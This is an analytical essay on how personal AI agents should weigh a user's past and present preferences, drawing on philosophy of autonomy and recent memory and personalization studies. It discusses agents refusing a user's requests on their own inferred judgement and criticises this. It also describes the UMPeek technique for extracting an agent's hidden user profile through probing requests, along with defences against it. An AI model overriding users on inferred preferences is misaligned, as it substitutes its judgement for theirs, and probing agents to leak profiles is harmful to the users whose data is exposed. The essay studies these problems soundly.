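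The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow what she wrote. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect even choices that look unwise because autonomy lets people shape their whole lives by their own values. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let them do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. Shaping their lives includes deciding in advance how others should treat them if they lose the ability to decide, which he calls precedent autonomy.

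Dworkin later distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a game, from critical interests, which concern whether what one values comes about. There is no point in giving someone a toy they stopped enjoying long ago, but we can still preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake. Similarly, the patient's interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading remains hers even when she no longer understands it.

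Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, sides with the present patient. She sees no use in serving interests the patient no longer has, because a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. She has also argued that severe dementia may leave a different person, whom the earlier one has no right to govern. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concludes that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that people may write directives without being well informed and are poor at predicting what life with dementia would be like. Whitton and Frolik similarly allow that a guardian may doubt whether the person would have written the same directions knowing the present circumstances.

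Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but disputes his picture of dementia. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family or about helping others, even if she is too confused to act on those values. Jaworska argues that such a patient still has critical interests of her own, and that other people should help her act on them.

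| | Whose interests should decide | The premise they reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dworkin | The patient's as she was before dementia | Only a person's present wishes can express their autonomy |
| Dresser | The present patient's | Interests the patient no longer has should govern her care |
| Jaworska | The present patient's, as long as she can still value things | Someone too confused to run her own life can't form critical interests |

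These positions also differ over smaller matters. Suppose Dana is 80 and has dementia. She has been vegetarian for decades and once wrote "never serve me meat, even if I ask". Her family is eating roast chicken, and she asks for some. Dworkin's argument supports refusing her. Dresser's supports giving her the chicken if she would enjoy it. On Jaworska's, the answer depends on what Dana still cares about. If the thought of animals suffering still upsets her but she has forgotten where chicken comes from, her family would respect her values by offering something else. If that concern has gone and she now cares most about sharing the family's meal, they should give her the chicken.

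None of the three would let an agent hold a competent user to an old profile. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If he then pleads for a transfusion while competent, Dworkin thinks his doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin thinks they should follow the document only if he is deranged when he pleads. He also insists that precedent autonomy applies only if the person actually made a decision about the circumstances they are now in. A guess based on someone's habits isn't enough, because then other people would be deciding what kind of life suits that person. On this view, Dana's sixty meat lunches don't count as a decision about what she should eat later.

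### Giving each self a weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tries to avoid choosing one self over another. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to an organisation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. Whoever is in charge today should choose on behalf of them all. In a simple case with no uncertainty, the value of an option *a* is

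$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i \, U_i(a)$$

Here *U* is the value each self places on the outcome if the person chooses *a*, and *w* is the weight the present self gives to that self. The present self may give less weight to selves with very different values, and may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices it benefits from.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies this to people deciding whether to adopt a child. Each gives three-quarters of the weight to their present self and a quarter to their future self:

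| | Value of parenthood now | Value of parenthood after adopting | Weighted value of adopting | Weighted value of staying child-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

The happy parent would rather stay child-free today, by 12 to 8, but the rule favours adopting. The unhappy parent slightly prefers to adopt, by 128 to 120, but the rule favours staying child-free. The unhappy parent would still be glad to have adopted, because by then they would value a child-free life at only 8. Being glad afterwards is therefore weak evidence that a choice was good. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein similarly objected to judging a nudge (a change in how someone presents a choice) by whether people approve of it later, because the nudge may have caused the approval.

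Paul also gives a reason to distrust the 128. She argues that parenthood can be a transformative experience, one that changes what people value and that they can't fully imagine beforehand. Pettigrew's method allows for this uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose parenthood would turn out to be worth either 128 or nothing to the person in the first row. Adopting then scores higher than not adopting if the chance of 128 is above about 19%. An agent could estimate that chance from data about other parents, but Paul objects that the person would be basing an intimate decision on other people's experience. The agent's long record of its user wouldn't help much, because all of it comes from before the change.

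Giving weight to future selves can also favour an option because the person would adapt to it. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri values a conservation job at 6 and a police job at 2, but would come to value police work at 18 if she took it. With equal weights for her past, present and future selves, police work scores 7.3 and conservation scores 6. Pettigrew worries that such a rule makes it too easy to abandon one's values, and would even advise people in an oppressive society to learn to like it. He therefore favours giving less weight to selves whose values are far from one's present ones. Aneri would then join the police only if her future self had more than a quarter of the weight. An agent that can influence its user could likewise make the user easier to please, as seen with some of the objectives that weigh preferences over time.

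The rule also doesn't settle whether the Russian's wife should obey the younger man or the older one. Suppose the young man values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and the older man's values are the reverse. Each gives his own values three-quarters of the weight and the other's one-quarter. The young man scores giving at 7.5 and keeping at 2.5, so he signs. The older man gets the opposite result and asks for the land back.

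Pettigrew has a separate test for outsiders. A nudge is legitimate only if the person's weighted values favour it both before and after. Neither giving nor keeping the land would pass. If someone hasn't settled on weights, Pettigrew requires strong evidence of how they would set them, because otherwise powerful actors could shape people's goals. He is thinking mainly of governments, but a company that runs agents for millions of people raises the same concern.

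### Whether a user is more than one principal

In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (2026), Michael Schrage of the MIT Sloan School of Management argues that the standard theory of principals and agents wrongly assumes that the principal is a single decision-maker. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described how people use commitment devices, such as hiding their cigarettes, to restrain their future selves. Schrage argues that an AI agent that obeys every message takes the side of "whichever self holds the prompt".

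In Schrage's example, a chief financial officer has told an agent to flag any vendor renewal over 5% before accepting it. At 11 p.m. the same executive tells it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and raises it with the executive instead of complying or refusing. For consequential decisions, Schrage also proposes that the system hold finished work until the user revises the request to reflect a changed assumption, goal, constraint or trade-off.

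Schrage is right that obeying the latest message affects the user's other wishes. But a person with conflicting wishes can still be a single principal. Parfit's general wanted to attack and later to retreat, and he had the authority to decide both times. If an agent treats Dana as several principals, it has to choose which of them to obey, and that choice can become an excuse to substitute its own judgment for Dana's.

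Schrage argues that the agent should follow a written charter, because the user wrote it after reflection and away from temptation. His sample charter tells the agent not to treat the latest instruction as automatically superior, but it also lets the user reconsider and reverse earlier decisions. He warns that an agent aligned with someone's preferences at one moment could stop that person from changing.

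The example does not address deadlines. If the contract expires at midnight, recording the conflict without acting amounts to refusing. Schrage offers no experimental evidence for the design and leaves the formal modelling for later. He also concedes that people may not want it, and that constantly deliberating about which self to be could weaken the agency the design is meant to protect.

### Asking for a refusal

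Suppose Dana often orders food late at night and regrets it. In one version, she tells her agent in the afternoon, "Don't order me food after ten, even if I ask." In another, she gives no instruction, but the agent notices that she complained about eight of her last ten late orders and decides to refuse the next one. When she asks for noodles at 11 p.m., the agent refuses in both versions.

Even if the agent is equally accurate in both versions, and Dana really would regret the noodles 80% of the time, only in the first did she decide that her likely regret should outweigh her request. She also chose the hour, knows the rule exists and can plan around it. In the second, the agent turned a prediction about her feelings into a limit on what she could have, which is substitution however accurate the prediction. Complaints are also poor evidence that someone wants to be stopped, since people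 grumble about late nights they would happily repeat.

An agent that notices the pattern can still help by asking Dana at lunchtime whether she wants such a rule. If she says yes, it has her authority to refuse, which complaints alone could not give it. If agents could refuse without this permission, a company could defend almost any refusal by saying that it was serving the user's better self.

### When Dana may take it back

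A rule that Dana can cancel at 11 p.m. with one message will hardly restrain her, but if she can never cancel it, she has given her agent a power that Parfit's general couldn't give his troops. As a compromise, a cancellation sent at noon could take effect immediately, while one sent at 11 p.m. could wait until the next morning. This fits Parfit's exception for clouded judgement because Dana identified the hours when she doesn't trust her own judgement, whereas the general gave no reason to distrust his later order.

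Dworkin's example of the Jehovah's Witness supports giving Dana the noodles. Hunger doesn't make her incompetent, and if a competent man can cancel his own instruction when everyone expects him to regret it, she should be able to as well. But refusing the Witness a transfusion would kill him, while refusing Dana the noodles makes her wait until morning or use another app. A short refusal that she asked for and can get around seems defensible. It would be much less defensible if the agent also controlled her bank card and blocked every other way to buy food.

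The rule also shouldn't apply to situations Dana didn't have in mind when she wrote it. If she has started working night shifts, or has diabetes and her blood sugar is dangerously low, the agent should order the food. She could invent such a reason to get her noodles, but the agent should usually believe her, because wrongly refusing a meal could do far more harm than ordering one she didn't need.

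Dana's case is easier than the Russian's in one important way, because the self who wrote the rule returns every morning, while the young socialist never comes back. If Dana begs to drop the rule three nights running, the agent can ask her about it at lunch. When a change is lasting and the user is of sound mind, the agent should follow the user's current instructions, because only the present self can answer its questions and live with the result.

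Longer commitments are harder to judge. Pettigrew's Fernando can irrevocably commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, although he expects that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks he should do it. *How should we treat our future selves?* suggests a limit, because it holds that people must preserve their future agency and that a later self has a "right to an open present". Fernando would keep most of his choices if he gave up a tenth of his pension, but not if he gave an agent permanent control of all his savings. An agent could accept shorter commitments more readily and ask the user to renew them. If Dana's rule lapses every January unless she renews it, she will never be bound by a wish more than a year old.

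## Ways for the user to correct the agent

Dana's current wishes determine what she eats only if they override everything her agent has stored about her. This can happen when the memory system writes its notes, when the agent asks her a question, when she edits her profile, or when a fixed rule blocks an order.

### Notes that can lose their force

In *HabitusMem*, a memory system that stores preferences as revisable beliefs, each record has four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and its status. The status is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the agent to stop using it. After Dana's message, her records might look like this:

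| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers meat | Sixty lunch choices | Weekday lunches | Superseded |
| Wants vegetarian food | "Vegetarian from now on" | Lunches | Active |
| Wants nothing too spicy | Message about her stomach | Lunches that week | Active |

The design starts from Bayes' rule for someone whose wishes can change:

$$b_{\text{new}}(z) \propto \Pr(o \mid z) \sum_{y} \Pr(y \to z)\, b_{\text{old}}(y)$$

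Here *y* is what the user wanted before, *z* is what they want now, *o* is what the agent has just observed, and *b* is the agent's belief. The sum accounts for a possible change since the last observation, and the term before it weighs the new evidence. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that Dana wants meat and allows a 1-in-500 chance that she has just changed her mind. That possibility raises the chance that she wants vegetarian food from 2% to 2.2%. If her message is 900 times as likely from someone who wants vegetarian food as from someone who doesn't, it raises that chance to 95%.

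The system uses a small language model, the writer, instead of doing this arithmetic. The writer reads the raw log and the current request, then writes the records that matter for that request. It starts again whenever the log or the request changes, so errors can't build up from one rewrite to the next. The SSGM design also relied on an unedited log. To teach the writer to update its records, the researchers had an earlier version read histories in chunks and keep a running list. Each step became a training example of replacing or withdrawing an old claim in response to new evidence.

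PersonaMem-v2 is a set of 5,000 questions about simulated users. With these records, one agent answered 54% correctly and another 48%, about five points more than with the best competing memory system. With the full history, they answered about 57% and 52% correctly, but the history took up about sixty times as much of the prompt. On VitaBench 2.0, the agents using the records succeeded in all four attempts at 13% of tasks, at least as often as with the full history. The user has little extra to do, but each new request took about 17 seconds of computing on one graphics processor.

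The update training and the labels contributed less than one would expect from the design. Leaving out the update examples raised accuracy by about one point for one agent and lowered it by about one point for the other. A version that wrote plain notes, without labels for evidence, scope or status, scored one to two points lower on the questions but succeeded on all four attempts for slightly more VitaBench tasks. Writing the records for the specific request mattered far more. On PersonaMem-v2, the writer saw only the beginning of each history, which would be a poor choice for Dana, whose latest message matters most.

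Two agents showed a more serious weakness in a small test with ten invented histories. The user withdrew a preference in each history, and the writer marked every withdrawal, but one agent respected only one of them and the other only two. When the user had replaced the old preference with a new one, both agents got nine out of ten right. A withdrawal only rules out the old preference, without giving the agent a new one to act on.

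Withdrawn records can be useful to the agent, although a program could delete them before the agent sees them. After one user asked the agent to forget a love of modernist architecture, the agent used the withdrawn record to recognise and reject three suggestions that brought the preference back in different words.

### Asking when the evidence is unclear

An agent can also ask before it acts on an old preference. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states of evidence. A preference is established if the user stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if later evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. In the paper's example, a user who has said she prefers savoury food starts talking about the bakeries near her, and later says she now likes sweet things too.

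The researchers showed people 500 conversations in five languages, with three people judging each one, and asked which kind of reply they preferred:

| What the reply does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
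| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switches to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even after a revision, people more often chose a reply that asked or checked than one that simply switched. They seem to want a say before the agent changes its understanding of them.

Eight language models were then tested in about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. When they had to choose among four replies, two of them suitable, they chose a suitable one more than 80% of the time, whether the user's preference was established, uncertain or revised. When they wrote their own replies, they used a suitable approach 83% of the time for established preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. Otherwise, they mostly kept using the old preference, often adding a question. When told which approach to take, they carried it out 95% of the time, so their difficulty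 was in choosing the approach unprompted.

Better prompts didn't fix this. Worked examples raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4, because the models became more cautious about everything. Training helped more: ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average score of four small models from 48% to 55.5%, and adding a reward for matching people's choices in each state raised it to 65.5%. Language models simulated the users and graded the replies, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement real users would notice.

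None of this helps when the agent is confidently wrong. If Dana stops eating meat and says nothing, the agent still treats her taste for meat as established, and nine in ten people in the study would have wanted it to act on a preference that established. The earlier arithmetic on the value of asking also favors ordering when the agent is 98% sure. The agent can catch a silent change only if something other than its own doubt prompts it to ask, such as reaching a certain date or number of lunches.

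### Learning how much to interrupt

Questions take up the user's time and attention, and people differ in how many they will tolerate. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests whether an agent can learn a user's tolerance from their reactions. It uses four simulated users, modelled on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* with the names changed. Each worked with an agent through 99 sessions covering four months. Each user had 14 preferences about how the agent should help, such as whether it should ask before acting, and these could differ between work and private life. Five of the 14 changed during that period, for instance after an action by the agent had an unwelcome result.

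The study combined four memory systems with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Memory system | Chose the right setting | Right both before and after a change | Right at work and in private life when the two differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.6% | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 14.2% | 22.2% |
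| MemOS | 50.0% | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| Notes in a file | 59.2% | 25.4% | 14.4% |

Random choice would have scored 45.2% in the first column. The three search-based systems did little better because a search for the current task returns earlier tasks, not the user's complaints about how the agent handled them. The retrieved text included a relevant preference in only 2% of the sampled cases. One user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unasked. All four systems stored the objection, but only the file showed it to the agent the next time it faced a similar decision.

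When the researchers told the agents the right setting, the agents selected it almost every time, but this didn't always change what they did. On the five hardest settings, only 59% of replies fitted the user's wishes well. Two of those settings concerned how to gather information, and on these the agents mostly asked too little and assumed the rest.

An agent that learns to ask fewer questions may miss changes in what its user wants. Suppose Dana sounds annoyed at a few questions and her agent stops asking about lunch. She then has fewer chances to mention that she no longer eats meat. The benchmark rewards an agent for respecting a wish for fewer questions, but doesn't measure what the agent then fails to find out. The agent may also apply that wish too widely. With notes in a file, agents carried a setting from work into private life, or the reverse, in 27% of the cases where the two differed,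 so annoyance about lunch could stop an agent from asking about money. Dana may also want more questions later, and an agent that has stopped asking is less likely to find out.

A sensible proposal is to let the agent learn when and how to ask Dana questions, but never let it conclude from her reactions that it should stop asking altogether. She could still turn the questions off herself.

### What users can see and delete

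Dana could open her profile and fix it instead of waiting for a question. In ChatGPT, she can read a summary of what the system remembers and correct it by typing a correction or highlighting a passage to change. According to OpenAI, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. A list of sources below a reply may also omit some of what shaped the reply, so an inference can affect an answer without appearing in either place.

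Deleting a fact takes more work than correcting it. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less but leaves the source in place. To remove it completely, Dana may have to delete it from the summary, her saved memories, her current and archived chats, her files, and any connected apps. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from the old chats.

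Users also disagree about how much of this work they want to do. In an FAQ quoted by the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI explained that the older list of saved memories often went stale because it relied on people to update it. The list could hold both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". But in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objected that they had used the list as "a lightweight configuration layer". For that user, an automatic rewrite could change a setting they had chosen. Some accounts can still switch back to the list.

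Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can view, edit and delete the information they have saved in Gemini, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes." Gemini's inferences about users are harder to inspect. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze* reported that Google was working on an option that would show users what Gemini knows about them and let them correct it.

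TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions for Muse to map users' contacts as well as the users themselves. Contacts who don't use Muse may not know that it has information about them that might need correcting.

A stop button may do less than the user expects. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the agent's browsing there, but Gemini may continue the task with another browser or tool. To cancel the task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's own text box. Turning Spark off pauses its schedules, and turning it on again restarts them automatically, so a task scheduled months earlier could resume.

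### Reading the profile from the agent's choices

Someone who can't see an agent's profile of its user can still work out part of it from what the agent does. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces UMPeek, a method for doing this with ordinary requests. UMPeek looks for a choice that the request left open. If an agent asked for a restaurant picks vegetarian places, UMPeek infers that the user may be vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries a different task, such as arranging catering, again without mentioning diet. It keeps the inference only if later choices support it and none contradicts it.

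The researchers scored the guesses on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many were right with how much of the profile they covered. With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619 across four benchmarks, while the best of seven rival methods scored 0.100. Much of the lead came from choosing each request based on the previous answers. On a smaller sample, UMPeek scored 0.651, and a version with a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281. UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, AWS and Mem0, where it averaged 0.50 with no more than three requests. The tests on commercial services used invented users and only facts that the researchers had confirmed each service still held.

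Dana could use the same approach as UMPeek, which the study presents as an attack, to check whether a deletion worked. After erasing "prefers meat", she could ask the agent to plan a picnic, a team lunch and a meal at the airport without mentioning diet. If meat kept turning up, the old preference might still be affecting the answers, or the model might just be suggesting what most people eat. To tell which, she would need to compare the answers with those of an agent that knows nothing about her, and ChatGPT's unpersonalised temporary chats come close to this. About a third of UMPeek's claims in the smaller sample were wrong, so such an audit would raise false alarms. It would also miss any part of the profile that didn't affect the tasks she tried.

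A seller dealing with the agent could run the same test to learn what its user is willing to pay for. Two defences that screened each reply separately still let UMPeek recover about 65% and 90% as much as it did with no defence. A third defence withheld choices that personalisation had changed, which cut the average score to 0.187 but made the agent less useful. No setting of this defence both stopped the leak and preserved the agent's performance, because the choices that reveal the profile are often the ones that make the agent useful.

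### Fixed rules

All these methods leave something to the agent's judgement or the user's diligence. Fixed rules can apply however confident the agent is:

| Rule | What triggers it | What it costs the user | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit instructions outrank inferences | An instruction covers the decision | Withdrawing instructions that no longer apply | Proposed as a general rule, though a $200 limit largely worked in the flight tests |
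| Inferred preferences expire unless reconfirmed | A set time or number of uses | Regular questions | Proposed, with tests only of related methods that fade or retire memories |
| High-stakes acts need approval | A purchase, a message or shared data | Interruptions and delays | In use, but tests show that people approve by habit |

A line in the prompt is not enough to enforce the first rule. Agents ignored clear labels marking records as withdrawn, and a warning only partly reduced the effect of irrelevant memories on tool settings. The filter in "Beyond Similarity" decides which memories reach the agent, but not which of them should take priority. A separate program could remove every option that breaks an instruction and let the agent use the profile to choose among the rest. This would work well for "vegetarian" or "under $200", but not for "nothing too fancy", which a program can't easily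 check.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) similarly distinguishes soft preferences, which an agent may trade off against one another, from hard constraints, which it must satisfy. If an agent simply adds up weighted scores, a strong enough preference for comfort can outweigh a request for the cheapest flight. The paper also treats asking the user questions and confirming decisions with them as actions the agent can choose. It proposes this framework without testing it in experiments.

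Expiry can catch the silent change that the agent has no reason to suspect. How often the agent should check depends on whether the user would correct a mistake without being asked. Take the earlier figures for Dana: 10 for a right lunch, −10 for a wrong one, 0.5 for a question, and a 1-in-500 chance of a change before each lunch. If she never corrects a wrong lunch, checking every *N* lunches has an average cost per lunch of about

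$$\frac{0.5}{N} + 20 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{N-1}{2}$$

The first term is the cost of the questions and the second is the cost of the wrong lunches between them. The total is lowest when *N* is 5, which means asking once a week. The earlier estimate of every five weeks was longer because it included only the benefit to the next lunch, but an answer also improves later lunches. If Dana would reject the first wrong lunch herself, a question saves at most 20/500, or 0.04, and isn't worth asking. Expiry is therefore most useful for things the user rarely looks at, such as routine emails and renewals.

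Google says it deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user changes the setting. Deletion is based only on age, so information that is still accurate is deleted too. When a preference expires, a personal agent should ask the user whether it still holds, and it should never delete an allergy just because nobody has mentioned it recently.

Gemini Spark is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes data, buys things or submits web forms. Google still calls the user's supervision the most important protection. Since people approve routine requests almost automatically but reject many detailed plans, an approval request should show how the agent's action differs from what the user asked for. Alex could easily approve "Book this flight?" but would probably stop at "You asked for the cheapest. This one costs $510 more."

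### Dana's agent with these parts combined

Suppose Dana's agent keeps an unedited log of what she has told it. When she writes "vegetarian from now on", it asks once whether she means only lunch, and she says she means every meal. After that, a separate program removes meat dishes from each menu before the agent chooses. The agent still uses her past lunch orders to judge how much to spend and which restaurants she likes. If it can't tell from a menu whether the soup contains chicken stock, it asks or picks something else.

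If Dana had sent no message and only swapped her lunches, the third swap in a row would have changed the agent's forecast enough for it to ask her a question. If she had done nothing, she would still have received a message on Friday listing the next week's lunches, with a vegetarian alternative beside each one. She can turn these messages off in the settings, but the agent can't decide from her silence that she no longer wants them. The agent also needs her approval before placing an expensive catering order, however well it knows her tastes.

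The combination is untested, and its weakest point is probably the Friday message. After a few months, Dana may tap "fine" without reading it and get chicken on Monday that she doesn't want. The agent should treat that tap as weak evidence of what she wants and give much more weight to her sending the chicken back.
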